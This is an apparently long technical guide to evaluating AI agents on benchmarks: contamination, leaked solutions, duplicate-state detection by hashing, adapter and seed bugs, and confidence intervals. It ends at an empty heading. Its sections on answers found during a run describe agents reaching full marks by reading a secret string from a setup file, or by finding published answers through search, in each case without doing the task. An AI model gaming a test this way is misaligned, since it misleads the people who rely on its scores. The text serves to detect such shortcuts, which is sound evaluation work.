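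*AutoRefine* uses both a loose and a strict split. On ScienceWorld, it uses two task families and separates only the variations. Of the 144 test variations, 135 are thermometer tasks, so the system's 80.6% success rate mostly measures performance on one kind of experiment that it had already practised. On SkillCraft, a tool-use benchmark, *AutoRefine* regroups the public tasks by base family and puts 11 families in the learning set, four in the development set and six in the test set. This stricter split supports the broadest claim in the table above, at least for families that differ as much as SkillCraft's do. The system solved all 36 test tasks, and a standard agent without learned material solved 83.3% of them.

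#### Fewer independent tasks

A strict split makes the success rate harder to estimate precisely. The 36 SkillCraft tasks come from only six families, and tasks in a family may tend to succeed or fail together. If all 36 results were independent, a perfect score would rule out a true success rate below 92%, at 95% confidence. If tasks in the same family always had the same result, there would be six independent results, and a perfect score would rule out only rates below 61%. The actual bound is probably between 61% and 92%.

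A standard approximation for the effective number of tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In the example with 100 tasks, the template split has 30 test tasks in groups of five. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 10 independent tasks.

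Shared templates can affect conclusions. On VisualWebArena, Che and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised the number of tasks the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts from 70 to 80. They resampled tasks to compute a 95% interval for the gain, which runs from 1 to 19 tasks. Resampling whole templates would match how they split the data. If tasks from one template tend to improve together, this would give a wider interval, which might include zero.

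### Measuring how much the split matters

The cleanest way to measure the effect of overlap is to train one version of the agent on tasks related to the test and another on the same number of unrelated tasks. Both versions then take the same test, so its difficulty is the same for each.

Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this on SkillFlow, a set of workplace tasks in five domains, including finance, healthcare and operations. They built a repository of rules, skills and helper agents from each domain, froze it, and tested all 25 combinations of source and target domain. On average, a repository from the target's own domain raised success by 14.20 percentage points, and one from another domain raised it by 6.99, about half as much.

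The baseline on finance tasks was 52.4%. The finance repository added 15.8 points and the governance repository added 4.5. But the healthcare repository helped slightly more on document tasks than the documents' own repository did (10.1 against 9.7 points). Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The experiment also can't separate memorized details from useful knowledge of a field. An agent that has learned how accountants lay out a balance sheet should do better on finance tasks, and that improvement would not be a leak.

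Comparing scores on two different test sets is less reliable, because one set may be harder. Huang and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the original ALFWorld environments, and it scored 81.4% on seen games and 89.6% on unseen games. Familiar rooms presumably did not hurt the agent, so the unseen games were probably easier for some other reason.

Running an untrained baseline on both seen and unseen games helps show whether familiarity with the rooms inflated the results. In the experiments with skills, the agent scored 62.6% on seen games and 60.7% on unseen ones without any skills. Skills from the original environments added 0.7 points on both. Skills from the modified environments added 3.6 points on seen games and 9.7 on unseen ones. If familiarity with the rooms had inflated the results, the gain should have been larger on seen games. However, the unseen baseline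 varied by about 5 points between runs, so this is fairly weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of familiar chores.

### Answers the agent finds during the run

All the comparisons so far cover what the agent learned before the test. An agent can also come across the answer during the test, and a perfect split by family would not prevent this.

#### Web search

Benchmark developers often publish their questions and answers online, and other people post walkthroughs, copies and discussions. An agent with a search tool may find one of these pages when it searches for the wording of its task. This is called search-time contamination. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because the page with the answer may be the best search result. It also affects models that finished training before the benchmark existed.

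An evaluator can search the trajectory logs for visits to sites that host the benchmark, for search queries that include its name, and for pages that contain both the task's text and its reference answer. The evaluator needs to check search results as well as full pages, since a two-line preview can contain the answer.

Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the logs show that it saw a published answer in four of those 60 cases. It is better to block the pages and rerun the four questions than to subtract four from the score, because subtracting assumes that the agent could not have solved any of them alone. If the agent solves one in the rerun, the corrected score is 57. Ideally the evaluator also reruns some unaffected questions to see how much scores change between runs anyway.

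Blocking known sites before the evaluation is sensible, but the list will miss some copies. Turning off internet access works for tasks that don't need it. For other tasks, a fixed collection of saved pages is safer than the live web, and the evaluator can search it for answers in advance.

#### Solutions left in the environment

The environment can contain the solution. A code repository may include later commits with the fix, and a container may hold the answer key or the output of an earlier run. In a security exercise where the agent has to break into a system to recover a secret string, the string may also be in a setup file that the agent can read, which lets it get full marks without breaking in.

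Three checks before the run catch many of these cases:

- Start the environment and run the grader before the agent has done anything. If the task counts as solved, something is wrong.
- Search the files, the environment variables and the full version history for the reference answer or for distinctive lines of the reference solution.
- Start every run from a fresh copy of the environment, so that no run can find what another left behind.

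Giving each attempt a fresh copy of the website is not always practical. Che and colleagues ran many attempts in parallel on shared websites, so they excluded test tasks that place orders or publish posts, because one attempt could change the outcome of another. This limited the test to tasks that only read from the sites.

A text search will miss a compressed or encoded solution, and the grader won't detect a solution in a file it never opens. Reading the successful trajectories can reveal some of these missed solutions, and it makes sense to start with those that reached the answer in far fewer steps than the task should need.

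## Detecting duplicate trajectories by hashing

Starting each run from a fresh copy of the environment keeps runs from affecting one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they use different tasks. An adapter that ignores the task ID will prepare 30 fresh copies of the same task. Runs of the same task sometimes produce identical trajectories, so the evaluator can check the logs for duplicates.

A cell with 30 runs has 435 pairs of trajectories, and a program can compare them quickly by hashing them. The hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 64-character code, and two different texts practically never share a code. However, similar texts don't get similar codes. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Comparing hashes therefore can't distinguish two trajectories that differ in one word from two that have nothing in common.

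### The check in AGORA

Zhang and Sun hash the system prompt, observations, actions and rewards of each run. They compare the hashes within chunks of five tasks, so a cell of 30 tasks has six chunks.

When trajectories from two different task IDs have the same hash, the cause is almost always a fault. The hashes match only if the agent received the same text, saw the same result after every action and earned the same rewards in both runs. Two ALFWorld games can open with the same words, but they soon differ, for example when the agent opens a cabinet that holds a plate in one game and is empty in the other. In WebShop, the instructions are normally different on the very first page.

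Very short runs are an exception. If the harness crashes before the first observation, the trajectory may contain only the system prompt, and then all the crashed runs match. The fault in that case is the crash rather than repeated states, so the evaluator should check the length of matching trajectories before attributing the matches to the adapter.

### Repeated states that the check misses

Suppose a bug makes the adapter serve state "ID modulo 10", the remainder when the ID is divided by 10. IDs 0, 10 and 20 then all start in state 0. With IDs 0 to 29 in order, the chunks look like this:

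| Chunk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task IDs | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–24 | 25–29 |
| States served | 0–4 | 5–9 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 0–4 | 5–9 |

Each chunk contains five different states, so all six pass, although the cell has only ten states. The chunks cover 60 of the 435 pairs and miss all 30 pairs that share a state. Comparing all 30 hashes at once would take no noticeable extra time.

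With consecutive IDs, chunks of five detect a cycle only if it has four states or fewer. Islam (2026) logged cycles this short in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*. He used scripted controllers instead of AI models to test the LIBERO harness in LeRobot, a robotics library. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. In one asynchronous mode, a single simulator started every episode in state 0, two parallel simulators alternated between states 0 and 1, and four cycled through states 0 to 3. Chunks of five would contain a repeated state in all three cases. Islam's run with eight simulators never finished, but if it had followed the same pattern, chunks of five would have missed its cycle of eight.

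#### Runs that diverge

Even a comparison across the whole cell finds only exact copies, and two runs that start from the same state often differ, even at temperature 0. Model servers introduce small numerical differences, for example when they process requests in batches of different sizes.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to measure how runs of the same task differ (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th token at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs by another model, the first 93 tokens were the same. One run then continued with "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other wrote "Let me check" and solved it.

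Zhang and Sun's list of hashed items includes actions but not the reasoning before them. Leaving out the reasoning helps in ALFWorld, where different reasoning can lead to the same short command. But if two runs from the same state have a 98% chance of taking the same action at each step, the probability that all 30 actions match is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. At 95%, it is about 0.21. An evaluator who compares all the runs in the modulo-10 example would probably still find a matching pair among the 30 and so discover the fault, but the number of distinct hashes would be much higher than the number of distinct states.

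#### Text that varies while the state stays the same

A harness may take the instruction from its own task list and the starting state from the adapter. If the adapter always starts game 0, the instructions still differ, so the hashes differ too, even though every episode has the same starting state. The agent may also be asked for objects that aren't in the room, and its failures will look like a lack of ability. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven robot benchmarks and found a related problem in one of them, RoboTwin. The episode's seed doesn't control the choice of instruction, so the same scene can appear with different instructions.

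Timestamps, session numbers and temporary file names also change the hash. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) replayed the recorded commands of coding agents in fresh containers. They used 26 rules to mask timestamps, durations, temporary paths, memory addresses and similar values, then compared each new observation with the recorded one. Only 70 of 94 trajectories replayed exactly, because commands in the others printed values that changed from run to run. On tasks like these, a full-trajectory hash would miss about a quarter of the duplicates even if the agent repeated every command.

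### Fingerprinting the starting state

These misses occur because the check hashes the whole run, although the fault involves only the starting state. A separate fingerprint of that state doesn't depend on what the model does later.

*Quantization for Action, Execution for Deployment* (2026), a study of robot control on LIBERO, uses a good method for detecting duplicate starting states. It hashes the task definition, the version of the scene's assets and the complete initial state of the robot and the objects. It leaves out the ID, the timestamp and the random seed of the execution. The study's 43,008 starting-state IDs had 43,008 distinct hashes, so no two IDs shared a state.

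The fingerprint must leave out the requested task ID, because otherwise every task gets its own fingerprint even if the adapter serves the same state every time. Islam's fingerprint includes the number of the initial state that the simulator actually used. This is less harmful, since a state served twice has the same number both times, but two differently numbered states with the same contents would still get different fingerprints.

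The fingerprint should also include the goal that the grader will use, because WebShop's tasks differ only in their goals at the start. The goal can also be wrong when the visible scene is right. When Chen and colleagues restored a saved successful state in some tasks of RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark, the grader still had another scene's target positions and counted the state as a failure.

The prompt needs its own hash. If two task IDs have the same state fingerprint but different prompt hashes, the harness has probably added new text to a repeated state.

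```
for run in evaluation:
    start = [initial_state, grader_goal, asset_version]
    run.state_fp  = sha256(canonical(start))    # no task ID, seed or time
    run.prompt_fp = sha256(normalize(first_prompt))

for cell in evaluation:
    flag any state_fp that occurs under two task IDs
for (task_id, seed) in evaluation:
    flag the task if its runs have more than one state_fp
```

The function `canonical` writes the fields in a fixed order, rounds coordinates and drops values that have no effect on the task, such as a session number. It should remove as little as possible, because a rule that masks every number would make a request for 66-inch shades identical to one for 65-inch shades. Shen and colleagues masked only values with a recognizable context, such as a process number preceded by a label. They fixed these rules using scripted trials before running any agents.

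The first loop over the results finds repeated states within a cell. The second checks that each task starts from the same state for every model and method. AGORA's ALFWorld results, for example, cover 30 tasks in 30 cells, so their 900 runs should have exactly 30 distinct fingerprints, but would have only ten with the modulo-10 bug.

Comparisons between methods depend on the second rule. When Islam mixed short and long episodes in a synchronous mode, four simulators received states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of the 4, 5, 6 and 7 he expected. If two methods' runs differ in length, episodes with the same number could therefore start in different states.

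An evaluator can compute the fingerprints before paying for any model calls by starting every task without running it. If 30 IDs give only ten fingerprints, it makes sense to repair the adapter before going further. The evaluator still needs to record fingerprints during the actual runs, because a task's initial state can depend on what ran earlier. Chen and colleagues found that the same RoboTwin seed could place background objects differently depending on how many episodes the process had already run.

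When an environment doesn't expose its hidden state, the evaluator can use a script that takes a few fixed actions at the start of each task, such as opening every cabinet, hashes the observations and resets the environment. This separates games that start with the same text, though the script can miss differences that its actions don't reveal.

### Matching similar action sequences

The state fingerprint can also miss a repeat if it includes an irrelevant value that changes on every run, such as an internal counter, because the same state then gets a new fingerprint each time. Comparing the agents' actions is a second way to find these repeats.

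A simple measure is the edit distance, the number of actions one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a value between 0 and 1. Two runs of 12 actions that differ in one action have a distance of 1/12, or about 0.08.

The right distance threshold depends on the model and the environment. An evaluator can run a few tasks twice from the same starting state, measure the distance between each pair of runs, and compare those distances with the distances between runs of tasks known to be different. If the two ranges overlap, the evaluator can still use the distances to rank pairs for manual review.

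Identical actions don't prove that two trajectories are duplicates. An agent that types "look" 30 times in each of two different rooms produces the same action sequence both times, so the reader has to compare the observations too. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) applies a similar rule to logs of failed software builds, where matching error text doesn't prove that two logs are duplicates. It removed 1,076 of 1,820 logs as duplicates, grouping them by confirmed underlying failure.

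A language model can also do the matching. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses a prompt that asks the model to group duplicate trajectories by comparing their tool calls step by step. The model can recognize differently worded calls as equivalent, but it may make mistakes, so this method works best on a short list of pairs that a measure that needs less compute has already picked out.

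### Duplicates without a fault in the adapter

Evaluators often run each task several times to see how much the result varies. At temperature 0, these planned repeats can be identical. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) simulated two-player games between language models, with 100 simulations per setting. Two small models, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B, produced identical trajectories in most settings. Planned repeats have the same task ID and different repeat numbers, so they are easy to recognize if the log contains both fields.

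Cached model responses also produce identical runs. NVIDIA's *tau2_bench*, a page of settings for a customer-service benchmark, gives a launch command with an option to store responses on disk. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests caching to make an agent's runs repeatable. But if five repeats of a task all read from the cache, the evaluator gets the first result five times. To measure variation, the evaluator should switch the cache off or give each repeat its own. A cache normally returns a stored response only when the whole prompt is the same, so it can't explain a match between two tasks with different instructions.

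The benchmark itself may contain a task twice. *ContextBench* (2026) combined 4,497 tasks from four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It removed 516 by matching repository names and issue numbers, then another 881 by comparing issue descriptions with an embedding model and checking borderline cases by hand, which left 3,100. Anyone who adds up results from these four benchmarks therefore counts some issues more than once.

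Duplicates within one benchmark appear to be less common, at least in the cases that developers report:

- *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 600 office tasks for teams of agents, had a unique ID and a unique request for every task. A search for pairs with at least 90% of their words in common still found one true duplicate and five pairs built from shared templates. The team rewrote the duplicate with new names but kept its scenario, tools and correct answer, so an exact hash would no longer match even though the two tasks remain closely related.
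- *PersonaCUABench* (2026) selected tasks from two web benchmarks, Odysseys and REAL, and dropped two because they duplicated tasks it had kept.
- *OS-MAP* (2025) reused tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. Many of the spreadsheet tasks followed templates, so *OS-MAP* kept only one or two representatives of each redundant scenario.

The pattern of matches usually narrows down the cause:

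| Match | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Different task IDs, same state and goal | Adapter fault, or a task listed twice | Compare the two tasks in the benchmark's own files |
| Different task IDs, same state and goal, different prompts | The harness added the requested task's text to a repeated state | Check where the prompt and the state come from |
| Same task ID, identical trajectories, different repeat numbers | Temperature 0 or a cache | Count the task once |
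| Same task ID and seed, different states | The reset isn't fully controlled | Don't compare methods on this task |
| Different states, nearly the same actions | A habit of the agent, or a fingerprint that includes too much | Read both runs |

If the benchmark's files show two different tasks, the fault is in the adapter or the code that calls it, and the evaluator has to trace how the ID was lost.

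### How duplicates affect the error bars

For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the 95% interval extends on each side of the score by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% success and 30 tasks, this half-width is 17.5 percentage points. If the 30 runs are three identical copies of each of ten states, *n* is 10 and the half-width is 30.4 points. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark with ten trials per task, gives about the same half-width for a single task near 50% success. In general, if every state has *k* identical copies, the correct interval is √*k* times as wide as the naive one.

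The formula is rough for samples this small. The Wilson interval is more accurate, and for six successes in ten it runs from 31% to 83%.

Copies are often similar but not identical. The formula for the effective number of tasks under shared templates then also applies to states, with ρ as the correlation between results of runs from the same state. For ten states, three runs each and ρ = 0.5, it gives 30/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 tasks, and the half-width at 60% success is 24.8 points. Unlimited repeats would reduce the half-width only to 21.5 points, because there are only ten states.

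Correlations in real benchmarks can be close to 1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. The correlation between answers to questions about the same rule averaged 0.896 over 30 models. Correcting for this correlation increased the half-width of the confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other.

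#### When to count unique states

If the copies are identical, the evaluator should keep one result per state and use the number of unique states as *n*. If runs from the same state vary, the evaluator should average them and calculate the standard error from the state averages, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ. *GYROval* (2026) repeats the statistician Evan Miller's advice to average this way in language-model evaluations, because several answers to one question are not independent. It also cites a common guideline that a related method of correcting standard errors needs at least about 50 groups, so readers should be cautious about an interval calculated from ten states.

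*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) follows this procedure for Craftax, a survival game. It runs ten episodes in each of 1,024 worlds, averages the ten scores for each world and divides the standard deviation of those averages by √1024. The sample size is the 1,024 worlds, not the 10,240 episodes. *WebArena Verified* similarly averages results on web tasks by template.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) is a good model for reporting a run count plainly. Its 1,080 episodes reuse 24 base tasks, so the paper states that they "are not 1,080 independent problems".

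Counting unique states works only if each state has the same weight in the score. Suppose the adapter serves state 0 in 21 of 30 runs and nine other states once each. There are ten unique states, but state 0 determines 70% of the average. If the copies of each state are identical and state *i* occurs *mᵢ* times, the effective sample size of the plain average is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum m_i\right)^2}{\sum m_i^2}=\frac{30^2}{21^2+9}=2$$

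Averaging within states first brings this back to ten. It can't recover the other 20 tasks, which still have to be run.

Duplicates can also make a difference between two methods look significant. Suppose methods A and B have the same result on eight of ten states, and A alone succeeds on the other two. A sign test, which calculates how likely such a one-sided split would be by chance, gives *p* = 0.5. If the adapter serves each state three times, the table has 30 tasks and A wins all six on which the methods differ. The same test then gives *p* = 0.03. Zhang and Sun use a related paired test on their 30 task scores, and undetected duplicates would affect it in the same way.

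Many papers, including *AGORA*, calculate intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results. As with shared templates, the program has to draw whole groups, here all the runs of a state together. In its robot experiments, *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) first draws task files and then starting states within each file, because starting states of the same task tend to give similar results.

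## Tracing repeated states to the environment adapter

An evaluator can find where a task ID was lost by following one ID from the harness's list to the environment and printing what arrives at each stage. Zhang and Sun don't describe a specific adapter bug, and most cases that other researchers have traced in detail come from robot simulators.

### The order of diagnosis

Repeated states can come from a logging error, so the log is the first thing to check. Some environments reuse one block of memory for every observation. If the logger keeps a reference to that block instead of a copy, each new observation overwrites the earlier ones, and different states look identical afterwards. Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for environments, has a checker that rejects environments that reuse memory this way. Starting two of the flagged tasks by hand and comparing copies of their first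 observations shows whether the repeat is real. If it is, the cause could be in any of five places.

#### Does the adapter receive the task ID?

The evaluator can print the task ID in the first line of the adapter's reset function. If the harness requested tasks 0 to 29 and the adapter prints "None" or the same number 30 times, the fault is in the code that calls the adapter. For example, the harness may pass a field named `task_id` to an adapter that reads `task` and uses a default when that field is missing.

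#### Does the adapter use the ID at reset?

An adapter can receive the right ID, copy it into the log and still open the wrong task:

```
def reset(self, task_id):
    self.log.task_id = task_id    # the log looks right
    return self.env.reset()       # the environment picks the task
```

This environment steps through its own task list. The adapter works as long as the harness requests tasks in the same order within one process. If the harness divides 30 tasks among three processes, each process builds a new environment and starts at the top of the list, so the cell contains ten states, each appearing three times. The evaluator repairs the adapter by passing the task ID to the environment and stopping the run if the environment reports opening a different task.

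The adapter can also load the wrong files for an ID. In LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO robot benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that the loader took each instruction from an old filename instead of the updated task definition. A robot could be told to turn the stove on when the grader required the stove to be off. Correcting the instructions raised one model's success rate on a group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. In another part of the benchmark, the loader read from a different folder than the one where the scene generator saved its files. Objects kept their living-room positions in a kitchen scene, fell from mid-air and bounced off the table.

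#### Does the seed reach the environment?

Many environments build the starting state from a seed. Zhang and Sun use one fixed seed for their evaluation, so an adapter that chose the game by seed instead of by task ID would open the same game 30 times.

Chen and colleagues found two ways for a seed to have no effect. VLABench, another robot benchmark, doesn't pass the requested seed to the separate program that generates the scene. When the user asks for a non-default task order, LIBERO-Plus draws the order at random before it sets the seed.

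A seed can also be passed correctly and lose its effect later. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) reports a case in IsaacLab, a robot simulator. The researchers had added a component to track the robot's progress, and the simulator drew a random number for it at every step, even when it didn't need one. This shifted all later random draws, so runs with the new training method switched off no longer matched runs of the original code. The researchers noticed only because they required the two to be identical.

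Two resets with the same seed should give the same state, and resets with different seeds should normally give different ones. If different seeds give the same state, the seed probably isn't reaching the environment. If the same seed gives different states, something else is affecting the random numbers or the state.

#### Does anything survive from the run before?

This caused RoboTwin's background objects to shift. The code that placed them modified its own limits during each episode, and the next episode started from the modified limits. Chen and colleagues fixed this by copying the original limits at every reset.

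To check whether state from task A carries over into task B, an evaluator can start task B in a fresh process, start it again after running task A, and compare the two state fingerprints. If they differ, some state from task A has carried over.

It can be difficult to return a text environment to an exact earlier state. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld engines have no general function for saving their state, so *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets agents go back to an earlier point in a run by resetting the task and replaying the recorded actions. Replay works only if the same actions always have the same results and the reset also covers any state outside the engine.

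*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) reruns an agent's recorded code in a fresh AppWorld environment of simulated apps and identifies each replay by a hash of the task, step and code. Matching hashes show that two replays ran the same code, but not that they reached the same state. The paper acknowledges that differences in restoration can affect its measurements. Hashing the state after each replay would show whether the states matched.

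#### Do parallel runs share an environment?

Parallel runs on a shared website can interfere with one another, so Che and colleagues used only read-only tasks. They note that the WebArena-Lite-v2 evaluation guide describes the same problem. A quick test is to run the flagged tasks one at a time. If the fault disappears, the parallel runs were sharing something.

The benchmark in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) makes such faults easier to find. Its 1,800 tasks use ten simulated websites, and each task has a fixed seed that determines all of the site's contents, including user profiles, catalogues and messages. An evaluator can generate the expected contents from the seed and compare them with what a run received.

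The sequence of states often indicates where to look:

| States for ten requests | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, … | The ID or seed doesn't reach the reset, or a counter doesn't advance |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … whichever IDs the harness requests | The environment uses its own task list |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, … with four parallel environments | Each environment keeps serving its first state |
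| Correct in a fresh process, wrong after other runs | Something survives the reset |
| Correct one at a time, wrong in parallel | The runs share a website, a file or a counter |

### How early stops shifted starting states in LeRobot

Islam studied a parallel-execution fault in LeRobot 0.6.1. LIBERO provides a numbered list of about 50 starting states for each task. To save time, LeRobot can run several simulators at once, each in its own slot, and start a new episode in a slot when the previous one ends.

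In the synchronous mode, all slots take each step together, and a slot that has finished resets on the next step. Islam ran four slots with scripted controllers that stopped after 8 steps in slots 0 and 2 and after 40 steps in slots 1 and 3. The first four episodes started in states 0 to 3, but the next four started in states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7.

These numbers fit a counter that starts at the slot's number and goes up by four at every reset. Slots 1 and 3 reset once, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 and 3 + 4 = 7. Slots 0 and 2 must have reset five times, since 0 + 5 × 4 = 20 and 2 + 5 × 4 = 22. They kept resetting while the slower slots finished.

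A later episode's starting state therefore depended on how quickly earlier episodes had ended. A harness for language-model agents would have the same weakness if its parallel workers used such a counter to choose each new game.

Islam also ran 16 controlled cells, one for each combination of two task groups, two seeds and four batch sizes (1, 2, 4 and 8 slots). Each cell had two separate jobs of ten episodes, one in which every episode stopped early and one in which every episode stopped late. All 160 pairs of episodes had matching state numbers and fingerprints. Within each job the slots finished together, so their counters stayed in step. A test in which all episodes have the same length would therefore miss the fault.

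The repeats in asynchronous mode, where a single simulator began all ten episodes in state 0, are harder to explain. Islam's own code froze finished episodes in this mode, and he couldn't determine whether that code or LeRobot caused the repeats.

#### Ways to prevent the shift

Hugging Face's *LIBERO*, the LeRobot documentation page for the benchmark, recommends using the same seed, fixed starting states and a single batch per task when comparing two policies. With ten episodes and ten slots, each slot runs only one episode, so no later starting state can shift, but all ten simulators must fit in memory. The page also recommends full resets for reproducing benchmark results, because faster resets, which don't rebuild the simulator, can produce slightly different camera images.

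A more general solution is for the harness to request each starting state explicitly. RLinf, another robot-learning framework, identifies each evaluation run by its task ID and starting-state number (*LIBERO Evaluation*). *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) fixes the seed of every evaluation episode, so with the default settings a task's seventh episode always has the same seed, however quickly the first six ended.

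Episode numbers are still risky for matching records from different files. Cherepanov and colleagues published their 22,500 demonstrations in two formats, and the episodes can be in a different order in each. One format's folders include a file of seeds and success flags, but that file follows the other format's order, so matching rows by episode number can attach the wrong seed to an episode. Length alone can't identify every episode either, because every task has at least two episodes of equal length.

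### Checking that two runs had the same states

Islam wrote a program that compares the logs of two evaluations. It checks five conditions, which he calls invariants:

| Invariant | Condition | Reason to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Episodes with the same task ID, seed and episode number have the same starting state, and the same fingerprint if both logs contain one | None given |
| I2 | I1 also holds when the two runs differ in success or length | No such differences in the logs |
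| I3 | Batch size and execution mode don't change which state each episode gets | Logs for fewer than two settings |
| I4 | Each run records a single execution mode throughout | None given |
| I5 | Every row has all 12 required fields, including the slot, the number of resets and the step at which the episode ended | None given |

Each invariant gets a result of PASS, FAIL or SKIPPED. SKIPPED means the logs didn't contain enough evidence to test the invariant. For example, I3 was SKIPPED in Islam's comparison of early and late controllers because he supplied only one setting.

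The program returns a success code whenever nothing has failed, even if it skipped an invariant. A pipeline that checks only this code would treat the skipped invariant as a pass. The program's `fully_checked` field is a better condition for allowing a comparison, because it is true only if all five invariants passed.

I1 can also pass when both runs have the same fault. If two policies ran in the asynchronous mode with one simulator, each log would list state 0 ten times, and every pair would match. The search for repeated fingerprints within a cell is therefore still necessary.

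I3 has a similar limit because it compares every log with a reference that may be wrong. Islam used the log with ten zeros as the reference for the asynchronous mode. The program reported 12 mismatches, five with two simulators and seven with four, although those logs contained more distinct states than the reference.

#### What wrong pairs do to a significance test

To show why pairing matters, Islam made up results for two policies on 40 episodes each. He used the exact McNemar test, which is a sign test on the pairs where one policy succeeds and the other fails. With correct pairing there are ten such pairs, and the success rates differ by 15 percentage points, or six episodes. One policy must therefore have won eight of the ten pairs and the other two, which gives

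$$p = 2\cdot\frac{1+10+45}{2^{10}} \approx 0.109$$

When he paired the episodes by number, 16 pairs differed and one policy won all of them. The success rates were now 40 points apart, and *p* was 2/2¹⁶, or about 0.00003, so a difference that could easily be chance looked like overwhelming evidence.

However, the example changes more than the pairing. If each policy keeps the same 40 results, matching them up differently can't change either success rate. The difference stays at six episodes, and the lowest possible *p* is 2/2⁶, or 0.031. A 40-point difference requires different results, which could happen if one policy started from easier states. A real fault could also cause this, but the example can't show how large the effect would be.

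The study's controllers were all scripts, so no trained robot policy ran with the shifted states. The study covers only one version of LeRobot and a few tasks. A public bug report had already described how resets shift the states. Islam doesn't estimate how common the fault is or claim that published rankings are wrong.

### Recording both sides of every step

Later steps can be wrong even when the starting state is right. An adapter can deliver an old observation, change an action or report the wrong reward. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) planted such faults to see which checks would detect them.

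Their experiments concern reinforcement-learning training, not language-model agents. A program called the trainer improved a control policy while the simulated environments ran in a separate process. The four tasks were Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal.

Gou and Lu altered the data between the environments and the trainer in up to 23 ways. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, with the previous step's values or with those of a neighbouring environment. They also falsely reported that episodes had ended, and they skipped steps and filled in the results. Each fault affected a single value, a small share of the values or all of them. They ran each version with three seeds. Two more faults affected only the trainer's log.

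#### Faults that the scores concealed

Most of the faults did not show in the learning curves, which plot the score during training. When a fault affected at most 10% of the values, requiring a minimum improvement caught at most 10% of the faulty runs. Comparing the final score with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. The faults were hard to see because scores also varied between fault-free runs. On Pendulum, changing one value moved the final score by a median of 15 points, while the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 11.

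Testing the finished policies in clean environments also caught few of the faulty runs. Of the 728 runs with planted faults that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. Most of these policies still worked, but their training records were unreliable. When Gou and Lu set every reward on Pendulum to zero, the log showed a score of 0, the best possible, while the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

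#### The step ledger

A *step ledger* checked everything sent between the two programs, using two records. Code around the environment recorded each observation the environment gave, each action it received and each result it returned. Code beside the trainer recorded what the trainer received and sent. A third program compared the two records step by step.

On the three tasks where Gou and Lu kept a ledger, it caught all 585 runs with faults in this data, identified the first wrong value in each, and raised no alarm in the 81 runs without such a fault. This is partly true by definition, because they define these faults as differences between the two sides. The more useful finding is that the method is practical. It added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum and worked with the environment and the trainer on different computers. The records for one Hopper run took 150 MB.

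The ledger couldn't catch the two faults in the trainer's log because the data had arrived correctly and only the summary was wrong. A separate list of episode lengths and scores, kept at the environment, caught both. Such faults also occur in practice. Gou and Lu tested version 1.3 of Gymnasium with six five-step episodes, each worth 15 points. In one reset mode, it logged two correctly and the other four as four-step episodes worth 14 points. Version 1.4 fixes this.

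#### Using a ledger with language-model agents

The detection rates from these experiments don't apply to benchmarks of language-model agents. Evaluation doesn't train the model, so there is no further training to compensate for a wrong observation, and one wrong web page can decide a run. But a plausible score is still weak evidence that the adapter works, and recording both sides is useful in either setting. For an agent benchmark, the ledger would compare:

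- the task ID that the harness requested with the task that the environment opened
- the observation that the environment returned with the text in the model's prompt
- the action that the model wrote with the command that the environment executed
- the reward that the grader computed with the number in the results file

The first comparison is essential for finding repeated states. If the adapter opens task 0 instead of task 17, the environment sends task 0's observations and the agent receives them unchanged, so a ledger that records only observations shows no difference between what was sent and what was received.

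Some differences are intentional, because a harness may shorten long web pages and a compressor such as AGORA removes old steps from the history. AGORA always keeps the current observation, so an evaluator can compare it and ignore the compressed history. For shortened pages, the evaluator has to shorten the environment's copy in the same way before comparing. This should add little overhead next to the model calls, because most of the data is text that the harness already saves.

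### An acceptance test for adapters

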